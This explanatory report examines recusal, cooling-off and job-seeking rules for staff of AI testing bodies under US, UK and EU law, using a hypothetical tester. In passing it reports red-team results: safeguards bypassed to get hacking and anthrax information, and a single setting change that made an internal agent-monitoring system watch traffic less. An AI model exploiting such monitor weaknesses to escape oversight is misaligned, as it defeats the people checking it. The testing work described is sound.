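# Cooling-off periods, recusal and post-employment rules for AI testing staff

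## Why staff moves between developers and testing bodies are regulated

People who test the most capable AI models often learned their skills at the companies that build them, and those companies are obvious next employers. Cooling-off periods, recusal and related rules limit what these people may do as they move. Recusal means standing aside from particular work because of a conflict of interest, while keeping the job. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a job ends during which some work, contact or employment is prohibited. The stricter form is a waiting period, during which the person may not start the new job at all. A lobbying ban lets her start the job but prohibits her from trying to influence her former government employer on the new employer's behalf. "Post-employment restriction" is the wider term for any limit on what someone may do after leaving, including duties of confidentiality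 that never lapse.

Developers are the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A testing body is any organisation, inside or outside government, that assesses their models.

### The testing bodies and what their staff see

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its job is to develop tests for advanced AI systems and support standards for them, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

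Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but no regulatory power, as The New York Times noted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

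The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The office buys some of its technical help from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

METR, an independent evaluator (a testing body outside government), is funded mostly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). More such organisations are likely. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a law California passed in September 2026 that lets private bodies seek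 official designation as verifiers of AI systems.

Testers see things that hardly anyone outside the developers sees, most obviously the unreleased model itself. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of a model's capabilities, its evaluation dates and even the name of the developer that supplied it to the researchers directly involved. Those researchers refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

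Testers also learn where the safeguards fail. The New York Times reported that AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. The team reports such findings to the company so that it can fix the fault, but until it does, the testers know how to bypass the protections.

It is less clear how much they learn about how the models are made. The AI Security Institute describes its access to companies' "development approaches" as privileged, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained.

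Some evaluators now work at the developer's offices with access like an employee's, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that such evaluators might examine training environments, the controls on stored model weights, internal messaging channels, incident reports and board minutes.

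A testing body that works with several developers holds the secrets of direct competitors. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Separating projects limits how much each employee knows, but someone who moves between projects over a couple of years may still learn a good deal about more than one company.

### How people move

The AI Security Institute (AISI) promotes the industry background of its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. On its home page, AISI advertises "senior alumni" of the same three organisations to prospective recruits. This is good evidence that people often arrive from developers, but it doesn't provide a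 rate because AISI doesn't break down its staff by former employer.

Higher pay gives testing staff a reason to move to AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". When those tours end, comparable packages will presumably still be on offer.

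Irving's career shows what moves into and out of a testing body can look like. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he went into government because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than safety teams at developers. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. The gap was not a cooling-off period. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he spent it on family travel, wandering around London and formalising interval arithmetic.

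In 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI for family reasons, return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit called Resolution. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended, and its founders include two members of AISI's alignment team. The founders considered joining a developer but chose independence, partly because people outside a developer can speak out about bad news more easily. Irving also said he would keep advising AISI, so his old and new roles overlap.

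Other former staff have taken a wider range of jobs. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, went to a policy think tank and then became a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Moves like his and Irving's raise some questions about confidential knowledge, but neither man left to work for a developer whose models he had tested.

Refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a developer would prevent conflicts of interest, but Charnock and colleagues think a blanket exclusion would be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the expertise. Most rules therefore allow the moves and try to limit the harm they cause.

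### Three risks and the rules for each

A hypothetical tester leaves developer A on 31 December 2023 and joins a testing body on 1 March 2024, where she tests models from A and its rival, developer B. She leaves on 28 February 2026, after exactly two years, for a job at B.

When a tester joins from developer A, she may think well of her old colleagues and trust methods she helped to devise, or she may have left angry and be keen to find fault. Either would distort her judgement of A's models. She may also own shares in A, but that is the easiest problem to fix because she can sell them. The New York Times reported that Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The usual remedy for loyalty or resentment is recusal on arrival. For some period she does no work on A's models, and a colleague tests them instead.

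A past employer can also be a reason to exclude someone entirely. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. If the Post's version is right, officials objected to the connection itself and did not have to show that it had affected his judgement.

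As her time at the testing body goes on, B becomes the greater concern. If she hopes to work at B, she has a reason to go easy on its models. She would have many chances to do so, because testers must decide how long to keep attacking a safeguard before reporting that it held, which results to include in the summary, and how sharply to word a criticism. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). A reviewer who wanted a job at Anthropic could have emphasized only the agreement without writing anything false.

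Limits on job-seeking address this risk. They may forbid her to negotiate with B while she is testing its models, or require her to tell her managers about any approach and recuse herself from work on B once talks begin. These limits apply to her personally and don't change her employer's finances. Kalkar and colleagues point out that when developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluating organisation has an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. It would have that incentive even if none of its staff wanted to leave.

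Once she starts at B, the concern is the knowledge she brings with her. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a developer's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. A confidentiality agreement covers explicit knowledge reasonably well, because a lawyer can point to a specific document or figure. Tacit knowledge is much harder to police, because she may improve B's monitoring system as a result of having seen A's and hardly notice that she is doing it.

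A tester who left developer A more than two years ago and now joins developer B has some old knowledge of A from working there. What she learned by testing A's models may be only weeks old, and she would not have it if she had never been a tester. She also knows the testing body's own secrets, including how it plans to test B's next model. If she phones a former colleague who is about to assess B, she may get a friendlier hearing than a stranger would.

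Each post-employment restriction covers some of these dangers. A duty of confidentiality forbids her to disclose what she learned, a lobbying ban keeps her from arguing for B's interests to former colleagues in government, and a waiting period keeps her from joining B until her knowledge is somewhat out of date.

### Why one rule cannot do the work of another

Suppose a testing body hires someone from company A, recuses her from testing A's models for her first year, and has no other rule. She spends that year testing other companies' models, including B's. If she hopes to work for B next, recusal does nothing to discourage her from being lenient toward B, and may give her more chances to be. If she is still loyal to A, she could help it without testing its models by writing a harsh report on B, because the two companies compete.

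A limit on job-seeking by testing staff is not enough by itself. A tester who came from developer A and hopes to join developer B can decline every call from B, finish her last report on its newest model, and open negotiations the next morning. She can know roughly what B pays without receiving an offer, so the prospect of a job there could still influence her report. The limit also does not address how she treats A when she first arrives at the testing body, and it stops applying once she leaves, when A's secrets are most exposed.

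Post-employment restrictions come too late to undo a biased assessment. Under a lobbying ban alone, a tester could join developer B on 1 March 2026, draw her new salary and tell B's engineers what she knows about developer A, as long as she did not contact her old employer on B's behalf. Her duty of confidentiality would forbid sharing that information, but it would not make the job less attractive while she was still testing B's models.

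A waiting period is a partial exception because it delays both the reward and the transfer of knowledge. Charnock and colleagues recommend it on both grounds, though they concede that it could make evaluators harder to recruit. They add that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator might pose less risk to a developer's secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

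However, the two grounds call for waiting periods that cover different employers. A rule meant to discourage leniency has to cover the companies whose models she tested, while one meant to protect A's secrets has to cover A's competitors, whether she tested their models or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, which appears to leave out competitors the auditor never examined. Charnock and colleagues would extend the period to competitors. The difference doesn't matter for the tester who goes to B, because B is both a company she tested and A's rival. If she went instead to a third developer whose models she had never seen, she would know just as much about A, but only the broader rule would make her wait.

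## Recusal from assessing a former employer

The hypothetical tester left developer A on 31 December 2023 and started at the testing body on 1 March 2024. Before anyone assigns her a model, she should declare her ties to A: the job she held there, any shares, any bonus A still owes her, and any partner or close friend who still works there. An ethics official or a manager then assesses whether those ties matter to her new work. Having maintained A's payroll software raises different concerns from having built the safeguard that her new colleagues are about to attack. If the ties do matter, she and the official agree terms, preferably in writing, that name the company, the work she must avoid and the date when the restriction ends. Her manager assigns A's models to someone else and removes her access to the files. After the end date, she may test A's models.

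Recusal is easy to get wrong. A declaration on her first day will miss a brother who joins A in October. Terms that forbid her to "test A's models" leave open whether she may comment on a colleague's draft report about them. And if nobody tracks the end date, she may return to work on A's models too early or stay off it for years.

American law fixes how long the recusal lasts. British and EU rules leave that to the officials who assess the case.

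### The American one-year rule

The Office of Government Ethics writes the standards of conduct for US executive-branch employees, including CAISI's. Its rule on former employers, 5 CFR 2635.502, appears in *Personal and business relationships* (2025). An employee has a "covered relationship" with anyone she has worked for within the last year as an employee, officer, consultant or contractor.

A tester must recuse herself because of a former employer only if that employer is a party to the work, or represents one, and a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. The work must also be a "particular matter involving specific parties", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines to include contracts, investigations and self-contained transactions between identified parties.

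A safety test of A's model very probably qualifies. In 2024 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the institute planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements to its models. That work is hard to call general policy. The case is weaker when a testing body downloads a freely available model and tests it without an agreement, since the developer may not even know about the test.

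The tester's year runs from the day she resigned from A, so it ends on 31 December 2024. She therefore cannot work on A's models for the first ten of her twenty-four months at the testing body. Someone who took a full year off between the two jobs would have no recusal period.

A staff member first judges for herself whether she should be recused, and she can ask her supervisor or an ethics official for help. The agency's designated official can also decide without waiting for her. That official may not count her reputation for honesty in her favour, which is sensible because an honest person can favour old colleagues without noticing.

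Even if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, the official may authorise her to test A's model anyway. The government's interest in having her do the work must outweigh the concern about appearances. The regulation lists six factors, and in her case they would probably come to something like this:

- how close her relationship with A was, and how senior she was there
- what the result of the test could do to A's finances
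- how much discretion she would have, since running a fixed script leaves less room for favouritism than deciding whether a safeguard held
- how sensitive the test is
- how hard it would be to give the work to a colleague
- whether a change to her duties, such as having a second tester repeat her work, would remove the doubt.

Two of the Office's examples are close to model testing. In one, the Securities and Exchange Commission assigns a new employee to an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage house they have just left. Because the investigation is so sensitive, the official may be unable to authorise this, but might let the employee review one of the firm's routine filings. Similarly, the tester might check that A's safety documents are complete while a colleague decides whether its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon. In the other example, a tax auditor near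 the end of a long audit learns that their child has taken a job at the company. The official might let the auditor finish because nobody else knows the case well and others will review the result.

Once a tester has been authorised to assess her former employer, she cannot recuse herself over the circumstances the authorisation covered, even if the test becomes uncomfortable.

The rule requires very little paperwork. She recuses herself by not participating. She may tell a supervisor, a coworker or an ethics official aloud, and usually does not have to file anything, although the Office calls a written notice prudent. An official who authorises her to take part must document the decision only if she asks for that. An outsider might therefore find no record of who was recused from a CAISI test.

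The rule also does not cover general policy. In another of the Office's examples, a Labor Department employee may help draft safety legislation that will affect a spouse's employer, because the legislation has no specific parties. By the same reasoning, the tester could spend her first week helping to write a standard for every developer's models, including A's. Her manager could still keep her off that work. CustomsMobile's *Overview*, a copy of the federal impartiality rules, includes a note that supervisors may withhold assignments because of appearance concerns the rules do not cover.

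The rule can apply to friends even though they have no covered relationship. In one example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine while a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee could reasonably conclude that people would doubt their impartiality, and should use the same process to decide whether to stand aside. A tester whose closest friend leads A's model releases is in much the same position, even if she left A three years ago.

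### Bonuses, shares and farewell payments

The recusal can last longer than a year if A still owes her money. *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, the Office of Government Ethics' guide for ethics officials, explains that a covered relationship continues for as long as a bonus or severance payment is outstanding. If A had promised the tester a fixed bonus payable on 30 June 2025, she would have a covered relationship with A for her first sixteen months in government.

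A bonus that depends on A's overall profits is more serious. Until A fixes the amount, a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars her from taking part in any matter that she knows will have a direct and predictable effect on A's finances. After that, the statute normally no longer bars her unless her work could affect A's ability or willingness to pay. The statute also covers shares she still owns. Where it applies, she can take part only with a waiver or exemption under the statute, so her manager cannot clear her by weighing the six factors. Many developers pay their researchers partly in shares, so a tester who has not sold hers may face a longer and stricter exclusion than the one-year rule imposes.

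A separate rule, 5 CFR 2635.503, deals with rewards that companies give people for going into government. The regulation now calls such a reward a "covered payment", while older guidance calls it an "extraordinary payment". According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, the rule applies to anything worth more than $10,000, including an investment interest, if the employer decided to give it after learning that the person was a candidate for a government job or had accepted one. It exempts payments from an established programme that treats people entering government no better than other leavers.

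Suppose A learns that the tester is leaving for the testing body and gives her an unplanned $50,000 on 15 February 2024. She must recuse herself from any particular matter in which A is a party for two years from the day she received the money, until mid-February 2026. That is about two weeks before she leaves government, so she would be unable to test A's models for almost her whole time there.

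This rule has no reasonable-person test, so her feeling grateful or not makes no difference. The agency head or a delegate can waive the recusal in writing, but only after finding that the sum was too small to make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality. The two-year rule would not apply if A had paid the same $50,000 as severance that every departing researcher receives under a written policy.

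No CAISI policy on former employers is public, so outsiders can consult only the government-wide rules. Those rules would have complicated the work of Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who briefly had the job of leading CAISI in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a LinkedIn profile showing him at Anthropic from December 2024. If he resigned from Anthropic that spring to take the post, his covered relationship would have lasted until the spring of 2027. For most of his first year, he would have needed an official's authorisation to work on Anthropic's models, or a deputy would have had to make those decisions. He left before CAISI could find out whether a director could work under those conditions.

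### The rules for AISI's staff

AISI's staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Code requires them to act with integrity and objectivity, and the Civil Service Management Code sets more specific duties. Staff must declare any business interests or shareholdings, held by them or their immediate family, that they could further through their official position. They must follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing those interests, and they may not take part in a decision that could affect the value of their own investments.

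Neither code sets a period during which a civil servant must stand aside from matters involving a former employer. If the tester joined AISI with no shares in A and no money owed to her, whether she had to recuse herself would depend on her department's own policy and her manager's judgement.

Sarah Munby was the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when she wrote to a House of Lords committee in October 2023. She wrote that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department, but she did not set out those procedures in the letter (Munby, 2023).

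AISI has no public policy on former employers. The registers of interests that DSIT (2024) lists cover board and committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly, but not ordinary testers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AISI kept Geoffrey Irving away from Google DeepMind's models when he arrived in April 2024, four months after leaving the company. The American rule would have kept him away from them until that December, unless an official had authorised him to take part. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her recusal terms, if she has any, are not public either.

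Such reticence seems normal in the department. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) concerns the new managing partner of Sovereign AI, a British government unit that backs AI companies. It says that her recusal from decisions involving her personal or financial interests is standard practice, and that she agreed the details with the permanent secretary, the department's top official. It does not name any companies or decisions.

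The policy that Munby described may also be out of date. In July 2026 the government announced in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that it would divide DSIT's responsibilities among other departments. AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT on 30 November, when AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) there. It is unclear which department's conflict-of-interest policy AISI's testers now follow.

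### The Hogarth agreement

The fullest public account of a conflict of interest at AISI concerns its chair, Ian Hogarth. He had never worked for a frontier developer, but when he became chair in June 2023, he held investments in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* states that Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty, although officials did not consider Faculty within scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal profit from them. He sold the other shares at their value on the date he became chair, in June 2023, so he gained nothing from any later rise. Hogarth called the decision "expensive". The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

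He also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his government role with his outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to recuse himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.

Much of the agreement remains private. Munby told the Lords committee that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. She said they had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and that regular checks would follow as the taskforce's work changed. DSIT added a declaration of his interests to its public registers on 18 October 2024, almost exactly a year after her letter. The February 2025 version summarises what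 it calls the principal requirements. It lists six companies under his directorships and shareholdings, but does not name the other financial interests that officials judged unrelated to AISI's work or explain how the Stability AI arrangement works.

None of the published terms requires Hogarth to recuse himself from AISI's assessments of any developer's models. The agreement relies on the sale of his shares to address conflicts of interest in those assessments. His recusal at Plural instead stops him from using what he learns at AISI to invest.

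This is a reasonable way to deal with an investor, because a sale at a fixed price removes most of the financial motive. It is a poor model for the tester, who can sell her shares in A, as he sold his in Anthropic, but will still have five years of friendships at A and the habit of thinking that its methods are the right ones. Recusal is even harder to rely on when someone holds a developer post at the same time, as Matt Clifford did while he chaired the research funder ARIA. His case led the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether some conflicts are too significant for recusal.

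### Articles 11 and 11a of the EU Staff Regulations

The European Commission's AI Office has to consider conflicts of interest before it hires anyone. Under Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations, a candidate must use a specific form to report any actual or potential conflict to the appointing authority, the part of the institution with the legal power to hire. The authority examines whether the candidate has a personal interest that would impair her independence and takes any conflict into account in a reasoned opinion. The same duties apply to temporary and contract staff.

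Article 11 also forbids her to accept payments from outside the institution without permission, except for services she performed before her appointment. An ordinary bonus for last year's work at A would therefore be allowed. A gift from A to mark her move into government would need permission, however small, whereas the American rule on farewell payments begins at $10,000. But the American rule automatically requires two years of recusal, while Article 11 sets no automatic consequence.

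Once she is in the job, Article 11a bars her from dealing with any matter in which she has a direct or indirect personal interest that would impair her independence. If her manager assigns her such a matter, she must tell the appointing authority immediately, and the authority must take appropriate measures, which may include relieving her of responsibility for it. She also may not keep or acquire an interest in a company under the institution's authority if the kind or size of the interest might impair her independence. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, so she would almost certainly have to sell any substantial holding in A.

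The article mentions family and financial interests in particular, but not former employers, and it sets no recusal period. EU judges have read the duty broadly, so it can cover ties that would only look to outsiders like a threat to an official's independence, which could well include a recent job at A.

Without a fixed period, the appointing authority could match the length of recusal to the person's former role. It could bar a former head of safety at A from assessing the company's models for three years, and let a former junior engineer start after three months. The American rule would bar both for one year. But the authority could also decide that six weeks was enough for the head of safety, and an outsider would have no standard by which to object. The AI Office has no public policy on former employers that would show how it makes these decisions.

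### Ten testers

Model testing bodies are small and draw much of their staff from the same few companies, a difficulty that large regulators seldom have. Suppose a testing body has ten testers, of whom four came from developer A, three from developer B and three from universities. All seven former developer employees are still within their recusal periods, and nobody has worked for both companies.

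Six people can test A's model and seven can test B's. Only the three from universities can work on a report that compares the two.

The body can test both models at once by assigning the three people from B to A's model, the four people from A to B's, and the other three wherever they are needed. But then former employees of each company are judging its main rival. The American rule would not automatically stop someone loyal to A from marking B's model down, because A is not a party to that test. If the testing body also excluded rivals' former employees, only three people could test either model.

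A headcount also doesn't show which skills the remaining staff have. Suppose only two of the ten know enough biology to judge whether a model's advice about dangerous pathogens would work, and every pair is equally likely to be those two. In six of the 45 possible pairs, both biologists came from A, so there is a 13% chance that nobody qualified can test A's model. In 21 pairs, neither biologist came from a university, so there is a 47% chance that nobody qualified can work on the comparison.

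These figures describe the worst moment, when everyone has just arrived. If people instead join at a steady rate, stay for two years and, like the hypothetical tester, spend ten months recused, an average of about three of the seven would be recused at any one time. About seven of the ten testers could then work on a comparison. The shortage is worst in a new institute, or in one that has just hired a large group from a single company. AISI is big enough to cover most absences, although a team with a narrow specialism may still have only two or three people who can do the work. CAISI has a far smaller budget and is much less able to cover absences.

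### Shared tests and informal advice

Keeping the tester off A's models does not remove her influence over their results, because testing bodies reuse their tools. The New York Times reported that four AISI experts got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by using a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions. A tool like that can work on any developer's model, so if the tester wrote it and her colleagues use it on A's model, she has affected A's result.

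She could do this innocently. Suppose she spent two years at A building a filter that catches a particular kind of disguised request. When she designs an attack for general use, she may leave that kind out because her experience at A taught her that it never works. The attack then has no special advantage against A's other defences, but B's model is never tested on the one kind of request that might have beaten it. Setting thresholds raises the same problem. If she helps decide that a safeguard must block 95% of attacks to pass, and she knows that A's usually blocks 96%, she has come close to deciding A's result.

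Excluding her from all shared work would leave her with little useful work for her first ten months. A testing body could instead let her contribute to a test. Someone without ties to A could then approve the final version and set the threshold before anyone sees a result. The body could run the same version on every developer's model and record who wrote each part. If A's model did suspiciously well, a colleague could at least check whether she had written the section it passed.

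Informal advice is harder to control. A colleague who cannot get past A's safeguards might ask her over lunch where they usually break. Federal ethics rules count advice as participation, so an answer about that test could breach her recusal even if she never touched the model. The colleague may not know that she is recused, because the American rule lets her tell a supervisor and nobody else. A short list of recusals visible to the whole team would easily fix that.

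Requests can also come from outside the team. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Someone in that office who wanted a quick opinion on a model would have no particular reason to know who was recused from testing it.

Codenames like the ones METR uses make accidental help less likely, since the tester can't advise on A's model if she doesn't know that anyone is testing it. But if a colleague describes a puzzling result from "playful-panda" without naming the developer, the tester might recognise the model and answer before either of them thinks about her recusal.

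### Losing the people who know a model best

One objection is that recusal removes the people whom the testing body hired for their knowledge. The tester may know which of A's safeguards the company rushed, or which prompts bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Without her, the team might miss a dangerous capability and report that the model is safe. Such an omission is harder to notice than bias, which can make a report look odd to a careful reader.

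The objection is strong, but it overstates what she could contribute. Much of her detailed knowledge of A's systems is confidential, and she probably still owes A a duty not to disclose it. If she may not tell her new colleagues how A trains its filters, putting her on the test does not give them that information. Most of what she can lawfully use is general skill, such as knowing how to attack a safeguard, which she can apply to B's model or anyone else's.

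Her special knowledge of A's models also goes out of date quickly. A developer may release several models during her ten-month recusal, with different safeguards and weaknesses, so by the end of 2024 she would know less that is useful about A's current models. Her friendships at A will probably change much less. This weakens the case for letting her test A's models early, but it also suggests that one year may be too short for someone whose main conflict is personal loyalty.

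Where her knowledge really is irreplaceable, the example of the tax auditor offers a way to use it. The team testing A's model could send her written questions, keep her answers with the test records, and leave every judgement to people with no ties to A. Under the American rule she would need an official's authorisation even for this, and someone would have to check that her answers did not breach her duty to A. She could then tell the team where to look without deciding whether what they found was serious. But she could still leave out the weakness that would most embarrass her old colleagues, and a team that knew less than she did might never think to ask about it.

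## Holding or seeking a developer job while still working for a testing body

By December 2025 the hypothetical tester's recusal from developer A has long since ended, and she is halfway through testing developer B's newest model. On Monday 1 December a recruiter at B messages her to ask whether she would ever consider leaving government. Under American rules, her reply determines whether she may finish the test.

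### When job-seeking begins in US law

18 U.S.C. 208, the criminal statute that covers a tester's shares, also applies to the financial interests of a company with which she is negotiating for a job or has arranged one. Subpart F of 5 CFR part 2635, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Title 5*, requires her to recuse herself earlier, as soon as she is "seeking employment".

A tester can start seeking employment without meaning to. Under eCFR's *§ 2635.603 Definitions*, writing to a company about a possible job is enough, and so is answering its approach with anything other than a rejection. In one example, an auditor is working at a contractor's headquarters when the head of accounting mentions that the division may hire someone and asks whether the auditor might be interested. The auditor starts seeking employment by asking what the work would involve.

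The tester doesn't have to recuse herself if she ignores the recruiter's message. She also doesn't have to if she replies that she is happy in her job and will remember B's interest, because one of the examples treats a very similar answer as a rejection. But if she replies that she can't discuss a job while she is testing B's model and would like to talk afterwards, she must recuse herself at once, because she has only deferred the conversation.

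Suppose she replies on 3 December by asking what the team does. She may now continue the test only if an official authorises it in writing, after weighing the same six factors that apply to a former employer. On 10 December she and the hiring manager discuss the job's duties and the gaps in her experience. That is a negotiation even if nobody mentions salary, so section 208 applies and she would need a waiver or exemption to continue the test. PolicyRisk's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* summarises the usual route to a waiver, in which she fully discloses her interest and gets approval in advance from the official who appointed her.

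These limits cover more work than the recusal for a former employer does. In another example, a Food and Drug Administration employee who is drafting a regulation on research criteria for prescription drugs must stop that work once job talks with a pharmaceutical company begin, even though the regulation applies to the whole industry. The tester was free to help write a standard for every developer's models in her first week, when her only tie was to A, but in December she would probably have to leave that work because of B. An exception allows someone who has sent an unsolicited application and heard nothing encouraging back to keep working on general rules, but not on a test of the company's own model.

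Neither rule clearly stops her from testing A's model while she negotiates with B. A poor result for A might win B some customers, but an official could well decide this is too speculative to count as the direct and predictable effect both rules require.

Her recusal normally ends when she or B rejects the possibility of a job and the talks stop. An official can extend it. In one example, a Securities and Exchange Commission employee fails to get a partnership at a law firm and stays off an investigation of the firm's client. Extending the recusal seems wise, since a rejected applicant may hold a grudge or hope to apply again.

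Subpart F also covers people whom a developer has lent to government. In one example, an accountant takes unpaid leave from a corporation for a two-year government job and promises to return afterwards. That promise counts as an arrangement for future employment, so the accountant cannot work on matters affecting the corporation's finances for the full two years. If A had given the tester leave on those terms, she could not have tested its models at any point without a waiver or exemption.

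### Who has to know

An ordinary tester can look for a job without telling anyone, unless she has to give notice to withdraw from work that conflicts with her search. She can't simply abandon a test, so she will probably have to tell her manager that she needs to step aside. An ethics official who knows the reason has no duty under subpart F to pass it on.

The STOCK Act of 2012 sets further requirements for officials who file public financial disclosure reports, most of whom are senior. A filer who begins negotiating for a job must notify an ethics official within three business days. The signed, written notice must name the prospective employer and give the date when negotiations began. If the tester were a filer, she would have until Monday 15 December to give notice of her call on Wednesday 10 December. She would also have to file a notice of recusal if there were a conflict of interest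 or the appearance of one.

The tester must file the first notice whether or not the talks conflict with her work. In one example, a filer must report negotiations with a publisher over a textbook. So an ethics official learns about B even if the tester has wrongly concluded that her work doesn't affect it. The tester can file both notices before negotiations start, which the Office of Government Ethics encourages but does not require.

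If recusal would remove so much of a person's work that she could no longer do her job properly, the agency may let her take annual or unpaid leave while she looks for another job, or take other appropriate action. A tester whose team is spending the whole winter on B's model could easily be in this position. The prospect of unpaid leave would give her a reason to put off answering the recruiter until she had finished her report.

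### Hoping for a job before talks begin

None of these duties applies while the tester is only hoping to work at B. She may post an online profile listing her experience, because it is not addressed to a particular employer. She may also visit B's office to hear what its engineers do, provided nobody discusses hiring her. In a similar example in the regulation, an army paralegal visits a neighbour's law firm and asks a lawyer about the work, and the visit is treated as purely informational.

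Whether someone counts as seeking a job can have little to do with whether they want it. In one example, a law firm calls a political appointee three months before the administration ends, and the appointee replies, "I am not talking to anyone about employment until I leave the Government." This counts as a rejection, so the appointee does not have to recuse themselves. Someone who instead offers to talk once a project is finished does have to, even though they may want the job no more than the appointee does.

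A recusal rule needs a trigger that an official can check, and an email about a job is much easier to check than a wish to work for a developer. If everyone with that wish had to stand aside, a testing body would have few people left. But a rule triggered by contact doesn't cover a tester who wants a job and hasn't yet discussed one. This gap is unusually important in AI testing because there are only a few frontier developers, and a good tester can guess, without asking, that a particular developer would want to hire her. She could soften a report in November to stay on good terms with that developer, and have nothing to declare until they first discuss a job in December.

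A testing body could narrow this gap by asking staff to report every approach from a developer, including those they reject. Managers would then know that B had tried to recruit the person writing its report. They still would not know about a tester who plans to approach a developer herself, so it would help to have a colleague review how each tester words the most important findings.

### The British condition on commercial discussions

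When a British official has a job lined up with a company, a standard condition bars her from commercial discussions involving that company while she remains in government. Separate conditions apply after she leaves.

This works well for someone who negotiates contracts, since she could otherwise agree a generous price with her next employer. It works poorly for a tester at AISI. Assessing whether B's safeguards hold is not obviously a commercial discussion, so on a literal reading the tester could finish the assessment on her last afternoon. Her manager would have to add that she may not assess B's models or help design tests for them. The Civil Service Code's duty of objectivity supports adding that restriction, but it doesn't specify when she must stop.

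The condition also depends on her department knowing about the job. She and B may have been talking for weeks before she tells the department, whereas the American duty to stand aside begins with her first encouraging reply.

### Paul Christiano's two posts

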